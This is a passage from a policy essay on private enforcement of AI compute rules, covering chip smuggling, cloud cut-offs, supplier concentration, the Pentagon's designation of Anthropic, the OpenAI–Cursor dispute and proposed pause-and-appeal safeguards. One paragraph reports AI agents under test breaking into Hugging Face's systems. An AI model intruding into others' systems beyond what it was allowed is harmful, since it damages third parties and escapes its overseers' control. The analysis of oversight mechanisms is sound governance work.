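
Supply appears to be tightening. A Shenzhen reseller said B300s had long been out of stock and offered older chips instead, and a trader expected the remaining supply to run out within two or three months. The remote access rule may delay that shortage, because some of the B300s it pushed onto the resale market could end up with smugglers. A buyer who gets chips second-hand from a struggling data centre may never have to deal with Nvidia or a server maker.

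### Microsoft and the Israeli intelligence unit

Buyers can smuggle chips that suppliers refuse to sell them. Suppliers have far more control in the cloud, but a cut-off can fail there too, as Microsoft's dispute with an Israeli military intelligence unit shows.

In August 2025 the Guardian, with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft's terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. A review Microsoft had published in May found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza.

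Microsoft began another review after the Guardian's report. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He said Microsoft had relied on its own business records, such as financial statements and internal messages, and had not looked at the customer's content. The records supported parts of the Guardian's account, including the use of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Smith acknowledged that the journalists had drawn on information Microsoft could not see because of its privacy commitments to customers.

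By then, seven weeks had passed since the first report. According to the Guardian's sources, the unit had moved its data, as much as 8,000 terabytes, out of the Dutch data centre within days of that report and planned to transfer it to Amazon Web Services. The unit lost some of Microsoft's services, but it probably kept the recordings and the ability to analyse them.

Zittrain explains Kraakman's distinction between "bouncers", who turn people away on simple grounds, and "chaperones", who monitor a client over a long relationship. A cloud provider resembles a chaperone in that it serves the same customer for years. But lawyers and accountants come to know their clients' affairs, while Microsoft had promised not to look inside its customer's files, so detection depended on journalists. Their report gave the customer time to leave.

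Storage is easy to buy elsewhere, and a customer can copy its data in days. A cut-off would probably have done more damage to an AI developer that needed a large training cluster.

### Developers without an outside supplier

Some developers have no outside cloud provider to suspend them. Among the leading American ones, these are Google DeepMind, Meta's AI laboratory and xAI.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent most of their compute, together used about 2.9 million H100-equivalents in December 2025. Outside cloud companies could therefore suspend at most 19% of the world's AI compute by acting against these two developers. xAI owned about as much compute as the 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI believes smugglers had moved into China. Google and Meta are among the largest owners of AI compute. Both use much of theirs for advertising, search or services for other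 companies rather than to develop leading models, but either could put more of it into training without asking an outside provider.

A chipmaker can still refuse to sell new chips to a developer that owns its data centres, but the chips already installed will keep working. Google is less vulnerable to such a refusal because it designs its own TPUs. SpaceX, which owns xAI, could suspend the capacity it rents to Anthropic, but no cloud company could cut SpaceX off from its own data centres.

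Kraakman's first condition makes this gap seem less serious than it might. Google, Meta and SpaceX are large American companies that regulators can fine and courts can order to stop, so a law could bind them directly. However, there would be no outsider with its own records of how much compute they used, and nobody to stop a training run during a legal dispute. A company's cloud division could in principle keep those records and stop a run, but it would be enforcing the rule against its own company.

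Neither an American cloud company nor an American court can easily stop a Chinese developer that has its own data centre in China. Chip controls are meant to keep such a developer from getting the chips at all, which is why smuggling weakens the controls so much.

### Can Chinese chips fill the gap?

Developers can also replace Nvidia's chips with Chinese ones. According to The Standard, Nvidia had 55% of the Chinese market in April 2026 and AMD had 4%. Other companies, presumably most of them Chinese, had the remaining 41% or so. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have started to move their 2027 hardware budgets towards domestic chips, 方 reports, citing Reuters. Freedom Bunker names Huawei, Enflame and T-Head as the beneficiaries.

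These chips are still not full substitutes. Ferreira reports they remain behind Nvidia's Blackwell generation for training. Developers would also have to adapt software written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Black-market prices support this view, because few buyers would pay five times the American price for a B300 server if a Huawei machine did the same job.

The long-term effect is less certain. Each order that Huawei wins helps pay for better chips, and Nvidia, American cloud companies and BIS can't police a developer that switches. A strict policy could therefore leave suppliers with fewer customers to police. Supporters of the controls can answer that Beijing was already pushing companies towards Huawei, Alibaba and MetaX, as Thubron notes in *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*. If Chinese companies would have switched anyway, selling them Nvidia chips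 in the meantime would mainly have made them stronger sooner.

### What delay is worth

A cut-off can be useful even if it doesn't stop everyone. Suppose a Chinese developer has $280 million to spend on B300 servers. At October's prices, it could buy 100 servers (800 chips) on the black market, while a developer abroad could buy about 3,700 chips with the same money. If training speed rises in proportion to the number of chips, a run that takes the foreign developer 60 days would take the Chinese developer about 280. Once the model was finished, the smaller cluster could also serve only about a fifth as many users.

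This may be enough for a government that wants its own companies to stay ahead. President Trump has said the United States might allow Blackwell sales to China in two or three years, once a newer generation is available, which suggests the aim is to keep a lead rather than to deny China the chips forever.

Delay helps less if the aim is to stop anyone from training a particular kind of dangerous model. The developer still finishes, 220 days later in this example, and can then copy the model as often as it likes. The extra time helps only if others use it, for instance to build defences or negotiate an agreement. In the Israeli case, moving the data delayed the customer so little that the cut-off served mainly to state Microsoft's terms publicly.

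Even if cutting off supply usefully delays rule-breakers, the benefit has to justify the burden on lawful customers. Tuch argues that gatekeeper liability makes sense only if, together with direct penalties, it deters wrongdoing more cheaply than the alternatives, and that this is very hard to establish. The price data don't settle the question for compute, but they suggest that direct prosecution matters, since prices rose sharply after the charges against Liaw and before most of Nvidia's known restrictions. A government that leaves enforcement to suppliers and cuts back on its own investigators would probably lose one of the more effective parts of the system.

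## Does private enforcement spread power or concentrate it?

Private enforcement spreads power if a customer refused by one supplier can get compute from another that decides independently, but it concentrates power if the suppliers share a chipmaker, a blacklist or a government. Three American companies received about two thirds of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure in mid-2026, and most cloud companies depend on Nvidia's chips, so a refused customer often has fewer independent alternatives than there are suppliers. The US government can also pressure the suppliers, and several of them compete with the AI developers they supply.

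### The case for many enforcers

A developer wrongly refused by a licensing agency has to persuade the agency to reverse its decision or win in court, but one wrongly refused by a cloud company can switch to another provider. Parler eventually found a new host this way, without needing a court ruling.

A company also has less power over its customers than a state does. Smith pointed out that Microsoft "is not a government or a country" in his message to employees about the Israeli intelligence unit, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. Microsoft could stop serving the unit, but it could not fine anyone, search an office or forbid Amazon from taking over the work.

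Competition gives suppliers some reason to be careful, since a cloud company that drops too many lawful customers loses business to its rivals. Different companies can also try different rules, and one company's bad policy does not bind the rest. An official who wants to silence a developer has to win over several suppliers, any of which might refuse or tell a journalist. A government can also start quickly by relying on suppliers, whereas a new agency might need years to hire people who understand data centres.

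These advantages depend on there being several suppliers that decide separately, any one of which could meet the customer's needs.

### Who supplies the cloud, the chips and the factories

Amazon, Microsoft and Google together took 67% of business spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*, which uses data from the market analysts Synergy Research Group. Their combined share was 61% in the third quarter of 2023, 62% a year later and 63% a year after that, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). The four-point rise over the next three quarters is much faster, so a revision of the data may explain part of it.

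The neoclouds have done little to change this so far. TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion* reports that CoreWeave, the most successful neocloud, went from almost no cloud revenue to more than $1.5 billion a quarter in the two years to the end of 2025. That put it in the top ten cloud providers, with about 1.3% of the market.

Economists often measure concentration by adding the squares of companies' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and the 2023 US merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. At the end of 2025, Amazon had 28% of the cloud market, Microsoft 21% and Google 14%. Together they contribute 28² + 21² + 14² = 1,421. If no other company had more than 4%, the total would be below 1,570. By this measure the cloud market is only moderately concentrated, and a customer refused by one provider can go to another.

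However, the figures cover all kinds of cloud service, and a company that rents out storage and web servers may have few AI chips to offer. Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated. Five companies had 71% of it at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count.

There is much less choice further up the supply chain. According to *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, Nvidia leads the market for AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates their manufacture, and the Dutch company ASML is the only producer of the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require. The concentration score for those machines is 10,000. TSMC also makes AMD's AI chips and Google's TPUs, so buying from a rival of Nvidia usually still means depending on TSMC. The main exceptions are Chinese chips made in Chinese factories.

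ASML doesn't know which start-ups will rent the chips that its machines help to make, so it can't refuse an individual developer. But governments can use its position against whole countries. The Dutch government, partly under American pressure, has never let ASML sell its most advanced machines to China. TSMC can be more selective, because it knows which company designed each chip. In October 2024 it reportedly stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, after one of Sophgo's chips turned up in a Huawei AI processor. Nvidia can go further and ask who will rent the finished product, as it has done in Asia.

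Location narrows the choice further. In October 2023 Lehdonvirta and colleagues recorded every cloud region (a group of linked data centres) belonging to six leading providers. Only 39 countries had any, and 30 had regions with GPUs. China and the United States together had 49 of the 101 regions with GPUs. Nine regions offered the H100, then Nvidia's best chip, and eight of those were in the United States. The census is three years old, and companies have since built a great deal in places like Malaysia. It also counts regions without measuring their size.

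The list of providers is probably less out of date than the map. Three of the six are American (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) and three are Chinese (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent). An Indian or Brazilian developer can choose among six companies, but only two governments have authority over those companies.

### A model of wrongful refusal

A simple model shows why the number of suppliers can be misleading. If each supplier wrongly refuses 10% of lawful customers, the number left with no compute depends on how the suppliers are connected.

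If each of three clouds wrongly refuses 10% of lawful customers, and they decide independently, a customer who needs only one of them has a 0.1% chance of being refused by all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If the clouds share a blacklist with the same error rate, the chance rises to 10%, because one mistake on the list shuts the customer out everywhere. If the customer instead needs three sole suppliers in turn, such as a chipmaker, a server maker and a data centre, one refusal is enough to stop it, and 27.1% of lawful customers go without, as in the earlier example of a chip seller, a neocloud and a lender.

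The table's final column shows the same structures applied to customers who really are breaking the rules, assuming each supplier catches 90% of them.

| Structure | Lawful customers left without compute | Violators who still get compute |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent clouds, any one sufficient | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Three clouds with a shared blacklist | 10% | 10% |
| Three independent clouds that all need the same chipmaker | 10.1% | 2.7% |
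| Three sole suppliers, each needed in turn | 27.1% | 0.1% |

The structure that leaves lawful customers best off is also the easiest for violators to evade, because both can try another supplier after a refusal. In this model, if suppliers' accuracy stays the same, making enforcement harder to evade leaves refused customers with fewer alternatives, although supporters of private enforcement sometimes claim that it is hard to evade and leaves plenty of alternatives. Enforcement can improve on both counts only if suppliers make fewer mistakes or someone corrects the mistakes afterwards.

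In the model, adding cloud companies barely reduces exclusion when all of them need the same chipmaker. Going from three to ten lowers it from 10.1% to 10.0%, because nearly all of it comes from the chipmaker.

Clouds with no common supplier or blacklist may still make the same mistakes, because they read the same law and look for the same warning signs. Suppose every cloud refuses the 5% of lawful customers who have a Chinese shareholder, and its other mistakes are random. Each cloud still refuses 10% of lawful customers, but all three refuse about 5%, 50 times as many as if all their mistakes were independent. Over-compliance by Nvidia's sellers is a shared mistake of this kind, since every seller may refuse a neocloud that has one small Chinese customer.

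The AI supply chain comes closest to the third row, with a few competing clouds that mostly depend on one chipmaker, but the match is better for some customers than for others. An American start-up that wants 50 chips for a month can try dozens of clouds, and Nvidia will probably never hear of it, so its position is close to the first row. A neocloud in Malaysia needs Nvidia's approval, then a server maker willing to deliver, and possibly a licence and a bank loan, which puts it near the last row. A developer that needs 50,000 linked chips may find that only one or two suppliers have them available. In all three cases, the connections between suppliers matter more than their number.

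### Weaponized interdependence and the International Criminal Court

A government can create something like a shared blacklist by giving independent suppliers the same order. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained how in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Networks for finance and communication tend to grow around a few hubs, because each new user gains most from joining the hub that others already use. A state with legal authority over a hub can collect information from its traffic, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also shut its opponents out, which they call the chokepoint effect. In 2012, for example, the United States and the European Union got the Belgian company SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks from its network, which carries most messages between international banks.

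Rules on compute can produce both effects. KYC checks give a government information about who is using compute around the world, and cut-offs let it deny compute to people far outside its borders.

American sanctions on the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague show how this works with a cloud provider. On 6 February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions over the court's investigations of Americans and allies, and the Treasury put the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, on its sanctions list. American companies generally may not provide services to anyone on that list. Khan lost access to his Microsoft email and moved to the Swiss provider Proton Mail, according to a May 2025 Associated Press report summarised in *Life under sanctions*.

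Microsoft's account of what happened has changed. Microsoft (2025) told Danish media that it had been in touch with the court "throughout the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official", and that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the ICC. Microsoft therefore confirmed that Khan was disconnected but did not say who disconnected him. A Microsoft spokesperson later told British MPs that the court had turned off the account, "not Microsoft". The company then apologised for an "inaccuracy" in this evidence and asked Parliament to correct it, according to a summary of The Register's reporting in Ground News' *Microsoft Throws Spox Under the Bus in ICC Email Flap*. It remains unclear who switched off the account and whether Microsoft gave the court any choice.

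This may not matter much to Khan. An American company provided the court's email and had to obey American law, so the US government did not need to contact the court or persuade a Dutch judge.

The sanctions also reached people through non-American companies. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge at the court, had her Dutch and Canadian credit cards cancelled and began losing access to Amazon and Google services, according to Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty*. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge, said he could not use any Visa or Mastercard, or order online if an American intermediary was involved.

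On 9 October 2026 the United States added the International Criminal Court itself to its sanctions list. The Treasury also issued four general licences, which permit some dealings that the sanctions would otherwise prohibit. One covers "Telecommunications and Enterprise Software", according to the titles reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *October 9, 2026* (2026). The broadest covers ordinary operations and winding down, and expires on 7 April 2027, according to National Law Review's *U.S. Sanctions the International Criminal Court Itself*. Until then a cloud provider can keep serving the court in many respects, but the Treasury can renew or withdraw that permission.

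The licence for software may reflect a limit on this kind of power, because a state that uses a hub against its opponents too often gives everyone else a reason to leave. Peter Harrell, a visiting scholar at Georgetown University, told Cybernews that he reads the licence as an attempt to avoid giving Europe's "digital sovereignty" movement more arguments. The ICC had already replaced Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German alternative, and some European governments had done the same.

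Switching away from American suppliers is much harder for AI compute than for office software. A European government can install openDesk in a few months, but it can't buy a European equivalent of Nvidia's best chips. Moving to a European cloud company also wouldn't help a customer that BIS wants to exclude, because the remote access rule covers American chips in foreign data centres, whoever owns them.

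### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In 2026 the US government used private companies against one of its own suppliers, the AI developer Anthropic. Anthropic had insisted on keeping contractual limits to stop the military from using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. The government responded in March by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws, which let it prohibit contractors from using Anthropic's products, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

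Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court and got opposite results:

| | Northern California, August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, on supply chain security in federal purchasing |
| Result | Anthropic won | The government won, 2–1 |
| The government's motive | Retaliation for public criticism | A bad motive by Anthropic is not required |
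| Effect | Permanent injunction against the designation | Designation remains in force |

The California judge, Rita Lin, called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). The appeals court in Washington said it had "no quarrel" with her conclusions but was applying a different law. The majority held that the definition of a supply chain risk depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The majority also rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims. By mid-November Anthropic had challenged this ruling too.

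The remaining designation does not bar Anthropic from the whole federal government, and contractors may still use Claude for work unrelated to the Defense Department. But National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* explains that contractors can expect both officials and the larger contractors above them to request certification that they do not use Anthropic's products in covered work. One Pentagon decision therefore leads hundreds of private companies to refuse Anthropic's products without judging for themselves whether Anthropic is dangerous.

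The case is about models, but the appeals court's reasoning could also apply to compute providers. The court relied on Anthropic's ability to influence its model, which Anthropic had trained and could in theory update. National Law Review summarizes the legal test as whether a supplier has the potential to "deny, disrupt, or limit" functions the government considers necessary. A cloud provider has at least as much potential to do this as a model developer, because it can suspend an account at any time. If the provider's terms prohibit mass surveillance and it intends to enforce them against a military customer, as Microsoft did in Israel, the Pentagon could make a similar argument against it.

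Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. If the majority's view survives, suppliers can enforce their own rules against most customers but will take a serious risk if they enforce them against the US military. That undermines the hope that private enforcers could check the state.

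The government's power over its suppliers is still far from complete. Anthropic kept its restrictions, sued, and won one of its two cases. A smaller supplier that earned more of its revenue from defence contracts would probably have given in.

### Suppliers that compete with their customers

Unlike a neutral enforcer, many compute suppliers stand to gain from refusing particular customers, because they also develop AI or own part of a company that does. Google rents compute to Anthropic and competes with it through Google DeepMind. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. SpaceX owns xAI and rents data centre capacity to Anthropic, for $1.25 billion a month according to a TechCrunch report cited in Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. OpenAI now sells cloud services too, and TechInsights lists it among the fastest-growing providers outside the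 top three.

The conflict can make a supplier too quick to refuse a rival. In the earlier break-even example, a supplier with $2 million of profit and a $300 million penalty at stake refuses a customer if the chance of a breach is above 0.67%. If the supplier's own AI business would gain $1.5 million from the customer's absence, refusing costs it only $500,000, so it refuses above 0.17%. If the gain is more than $2 million, the supplier profits from refusing even a customer it knows to be lawful.

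The conflict can also make a supplier too lenient towards a developer it has invested in. If the supplier cut off that developer, it would lose a customer and part of its investment.

Heim and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that such relationships had drawn the attention of competition authorities in the United States and Britain. They expected rules on compute providers to have only a limited effect on competition, because the rules would cover only the biggest providers and customers whose workloads cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. That would spare small customers, but the few developers that spend such sums are the ones most likely to compete with the hyperscalers' own AI businesses, so the rules would apply where the providers' conflict of interest is greatest.

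OpenAI's dispute with Cursor, which concerned access to models rather than compute, shows how hard it is to tell enforcement from rivalry. Cursor is a popular coding tool that lets programmers use models from several developers. SpaceX bought it for $60 billion on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor on 12 November.

OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* gives the company's reasons. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms of service, because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before. Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. xAI had used the output of OpenAI's models to train its own, a practice called distillation. OpenAI also said that its coming model, Astra,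 gave it greater responsibility for how customers used its technology. The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership, and OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract allowed.

These are plausible reasons to be cautious about a customer. But OpenAI had other reasons to want the contract to end, because SpaceX competes with it and Musk had recently lost a lawsuit against it. OpenAI's announcement named past violations by Twitter and xAI but none by Cursor, its customer of nearly four years. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said his company had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*.

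The market then worked much as supporters of decentralisation would hope. Truell said OpenAI's models served only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* reports that Anthropic promised to keep increasing the compute behind Claude in Cursor. Programmers could also have used OpenAI's models in Cursor through their own OpenAI accounts, or through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud.

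OpenAI never carried out the cut-off. It extended access when the November deadline arrived, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement covering Cursor, by then renamed Grok Build. The deal includes stronger protections on the use of OpenAI's models and their output, according to *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*, a Reuters story in The Standard. The companies did not publish the terms. According to Clubic, TechCrunch speculated that OpenAI wanted the revenue before going public and that SpaceX hoped to win OpenAI as a data centre customer.

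SpaceX got this result because it had something to offer. Nobody ruled on whether OpenAI's suspicions were fair, and a start-up with the same complaint but nothing to offer might have lost access on the original date. The dispute also ended well partly because Cursor had several other models to choose from, while a neocloud that Nvidia refuses has much less choice.

The case was not unusual. In June 2025 Anthropic restricted access to Claude for Windsurf, another coding tool, amid reports that OpenAI might buy it. Two months later it revoked OpenAI's access after finding that OpenAI employees had used Claude for internal comparisons, according to AI Central's *Access Revoked*. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use its models to build competing AI systems. A supplier that writes a rule like this and enforces it against a competitor has a commercial interest in how the rule is applied.

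### Would a state licensing body be better?

A government could instead create an agency to decide which developers may use large amounts of compute, leaving suppliers to carry out its decisions. The law can bar the agency's officials from owning shares in AI companies that compete with the developers they judge. The agency can also publish its criteria, give reasons and hear appeals.

But a refused developer could not go to another agency. In the model, a single licensing body with a 10% error rate does as badly as a shared blacklist. If appeals corrected four out of five wrongful refusals, the rate would fall to 2%, well below the 10.1% for clouds that share a chipmaker. To match three independent clouds, appeals would have to correct 99% of wrongful refusals.

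An agency can also impose criminal penalties. A developer that ignores Nvidia's wishes may have to wait for its next chips, but a wilful violation of the 2018 export-control law can bring up to 20 years in prison. An agency that made political decisions could therefore do more harm than any supplier, and the developer could escape only by leaving the country.

How well the procedures protect a developer depends on the law behind them. BIS, which already licenses exports, has weak appeal procedures. Anthropic had stronger protections because the government had to defend its designations of the company before judges, and two courts published their reasons within about six months. Those procedures did not prevent what Lin found to be retaliation, and one designation is still in force, but they let Anthropic challenge the government's motives in court. A developer dropped from a chipmaker's internal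 list has no comparable way to challenge the chipmaker's motives.

A licensing body would not necessarily replace the suppliers' power, because a supplier could still turn away a licensed developer. The remote access rule already works this way, since a BIS licence allows a sale but does not require one. If the agency, the chipmaker and the three clouds in the model each wrongly refused 10% of lawful customers, 19.1% of them would get no compute, almost twice as many as without the agency.

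## Which safeguards would limit suppliers' power, and what would they cost?

The most promising safeguard is to let a supplier pause a customer's access for a few days while a public body decides whether to end it. Researchers have proposed parts of such a system for compute, but most of the rules that would help a wrongly refused customer exist only in other industries, such as banking and electricity. All of these safeguards have drawbacks. A dangerous training run may continue during a hearing, and giving customers notice also warns those who are breaking the rules.

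### Limits on what suppliers collect

A supplier can't misuse or hand over data it never collected. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* therefore proposes that providers rely on chip-hours and order details, without access to the customer's code or data. Heim and colleagues would match monitoring to risk, with spot checks for less risky activities and continuous monitoring for riskier ones. Under their proposal, a provider could report a customer to the government only if it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, and would keep detailed records confidential unless an enforcement or court case required them.

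Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the United States used a surveillance law to order Microsoft to give it access to between 42,000 and 43,996 accounts. They suggest confidential computing partly because a government can't force a provider to hand over data that the provider can't read.

If providers collect less data, more alarms stay unresolved, and the customer has to produce the evidence to clear itself. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) puts more weight on evidence, and proposes that supervising authorities and independent evaluators have an enforceable right to see the evidence behind any decision to stop an AI system. An innocent customer may need that evidence too. As a compromise, the provider could seal its detailed logs for a fixed period and open them only at the customer's request or under an official order, though a thief or a later government might still get at them.

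### A public body decides, the supplier carries it out

Under Secure Flight, a US agency makes the decision and the airline only carries it out. A similar division of roles for compute would need formal channels between providers and regulators, which Heim and colleagues recommend. Perez proposes an emergency power to order a stop at the "infrastructure layer", which would include cloud providers and data centres.

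The United States would probably need a new law for this. Heim and colleagues explain that the president's emergency economic powers cover only transactions with foreigners and depend on a continuing national emergency. The Defense Production Act lets the government demand information from American companies, but it does not set up continuing oversight of their customers. WilmerHale doubts that BIS's present powers extend to computing services.

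A government decision is not necessarily fair, as Anthropic found in June 2026. Three days after Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend all foreign nationals' access to that model and to the less restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. According to Perez, the government cited a way to bypass the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national security finding, and it never published the order. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order, once Anthropic had trained a filter against the bypass.

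The order concerned models, not compute, but a cloud provider could receive a similar one. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". At a minimum, orders issued under such a process would have to be ones a supplier can carry out without cutting off people the government never meant to reach, and they would have to state what the customer must do to get service back. Perez surveyed 40 AI laws and other governance instruments and found binding duties to stop a system in only seven, none of which fully explains when operation may resume.

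Waiting for an official decision can also be dangerous. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Hugging Face needed no permission to defend its own machines, but a cloud provider might face an equally urgent threat from a customer. That possibility is the best argument for letting a supplier act before officials decide, provided that its action soon lapses unless they approve it.

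A public hearing may also expose intelligence. If an informant revealed that a customer was a front company, the customer might identify the informant from the written reasons. In some immigration and national security cases, Britain uses special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who see the secret evidence and argue for the person affected. They might also work in compute cases, though this is an inference from their use in Britain. The protection is imperfect because an advocate who has seen the secret evidence generally can't discuss it with the client, who may be the only person able to explain it.

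### Graduated cut-offs with an end date

Heim and colleagues would let providers ask customers to justify unusual activity, as banks do with unusual payments. This is the mildest response to a suspicion. Egan and Heim suggest that customers whose funding is unclear should have to explain its source or lose access. The provider could then lower the quota or pause the job before suspending the whole account. Each of these milder steps gives the customer a chance to explain, but also warns anyone breaking the rules that the provider is watching.

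In an emergency, the provider may have to stop the machines physically. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) advises against housing AI chips with important work unrelated to AI, because unplugging the whole data centre would stop both. An operator could instead unplug particular servers. Inspectors or cameras could confirm which ones were unplugged, so an authority could check that the supplier had done everything it was ordered to do and nothing more. But keeping AI chips in separate buildings costs money, and a small provider may have only one building.

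Expiry dates can apply to a cut-off or to the permission to use compute. If the authority does nothing, the customer gets its service back when a cut-off expires but loses it when a permission expires.

Most technical proposals concern permission to use chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences in the form of cryptographic keys, each of which unlocks a set amount of computation. The chip then shuts down or runs at reduced capacity until its operator gets a new key. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests licences with a time limit, which an authority could revoke by refusing to renew them. This is convenient for the authority because it never has to issue or explain an order. A late renewal harms a customer as much as a refusal, so a fair scheme would need to extend licences automatically while an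 application or appeal is pending.

Customers also need time to retrieve their data. The remote access rule allows 90 days for existing data centres and, according to Morrison Foerster, a conditional 30 days for shipments already on their way. These periods help suppliers and data centres adjust, but give customers no right of their own. The EU's Data Act gives customers who switch providers a right to retrieve their data, but a similar right for suspended customers would have to be inferred from it.

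Returning the files could be dangerous, because one of them may be the model that caused the alarm. A provider could return everything else and leave the disputed model with a neutral third party until the review ends. That party would need very good security, since it would hold models that somebody considers dangerous.

### Reasons, appeals and compensation

Heim and colleagues call for an appeal process but don't give the details. Two details, a duty to give written reasons and an independent body that can award compensation, are inferred here from Britain's rules on closing bank accounts.

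Unlike a banking ombudsman, an appeals body for compute would need engineers who can tell whether a cluster was training a model, and it would have to decide within days, because a developer may run out of money while waiting for a ruling. If it relied on the supplier's engineers to interpret the readings, it would not be independent in practice.

An appeals body would also need records. Egan and Heim would require providers to keep records whenever they supply or deny compute above their scheme's threshold. These records are meant to help investigators and let providers show that they complied, but an appeals body could also use them to see what a provider knew when it refused a customer. There would be no such record for a small customer below the threshold, though small customers are the most likely to be refused.

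Requiring suppliers to compensate customers for mistakes gives them a stronger incentive to check carefully before acting than requiring them to give reasons or hear appeals. But it may also lead them to ignore a doubtful alarm that turns out to be true.

### A 72-hour pause, with a guilty and an innocent customer

Suppose a customer rents 48,000 H100s and tells the provider it is using them to run an existing model for its users. On the 20th day, the provider's software classifies the work as model training. Compliance staff check the traffic between the chips and agree.

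The law in this example lets the provider pause the job for 72 hours. The provider must immediately send its reasons to the customer and the authority. The provider lets the job save its progress, then stops it and blocks transfers out of the cluster. The customer has 24 hours to answer, and the authority has the remaining 48 to decide. If the authority issues no order by then, the provider must resume service. At $5 per chip-hour, leaving the chips idle for the full 72 hours costs $17.3 million.

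First, suppose the customer is guilty and is secretly training a model that needs 10²⁶ operations over 60 days. The authority issues its order in time, and the run ends a third of the way through, after the customer has spent $115 million on it. But the customer may have copied out a partly trained model before the pause, and could continue training it if it found another large cluster. The pause also gives the customer up to three days' warning to destroy evidence elsewhere. The authority could avoid alerting the customer by monitoring the run in secret, but then the run would advance by about 1.7% of its total each day.

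Now suppose the customer is innocent. It had registered the run with the authority under its parent company's name, and an employee had ticked the wrong box on the provider's form. If each day's delay costs it another $1 million in lost business, a full 72-hour pause costs a total of $20.3 million. If the authority misses the registration and orders the suspension to continue, and the appeals body takes 10 more days to reverse that order, the total rises to $87.9 million.

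| | Guilty customer | Innocent customer |
|---|---|---|
| The authority decides correctly | The run ends, after up to three days' warning | Service resumes, at a cost of $20.3 million |
| The authority misses the deadline | The run finishes three days late | Service resumes, at a cost of $20.3 million |
| The authority decides wrongly | The run finishes three days late | Service resumes after 13 days, at a cost of $87.9 million |

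The right to resume after 72 hours protects innocent customers if the authority fails to act, but it also lets violators resume. Closing at weekends would be a serious weakness, because a violator could time its run so that the alarm was likely to sound on a Friday evening. The authority would therefore need staff on duty every day, even though they might go months without a case.

The slow appeal costs the innocent customer more than three times as much as the pause itself. The provider could reduce the loss by renting the idle chips to someone else, but the customer might then win its appeal and find its cluster occupied.

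Someone also has to pay for the idle chips. At a 10% margin, the provider would make a $34.6 million profit over the full 60 days, and refunding the innocent customer would take half of it. If the customer always paid, the provider would have little reason to check an alarm before acting on it. Charging the provider for the first 24 hours ($5.8 million) and the authority for the next 48 ($11.5 million) might be fairer, and would give both a reason to act quickly.

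The value of the power to pause depends on how many lawful customers are wrongly paused. In the earlier false-alarm example, a provider that tested only its 200 largest customers flagged one lawful customer for every five violators. If each wrongful pause costs $20.3 million, that is about $4 million per violator, a small price for stopping a dangerous model. The provider that tested all 50,000 customers flagged about 53 lawful ones per violator, which at the same cost per pause comes to almost $1.1 billion. That figure is too high, because most of the 50,000 would be far smaller and lose less from a pause, but it is another reason to limit the power to pause to very large workloads.

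### Rules on the suppliers themselves

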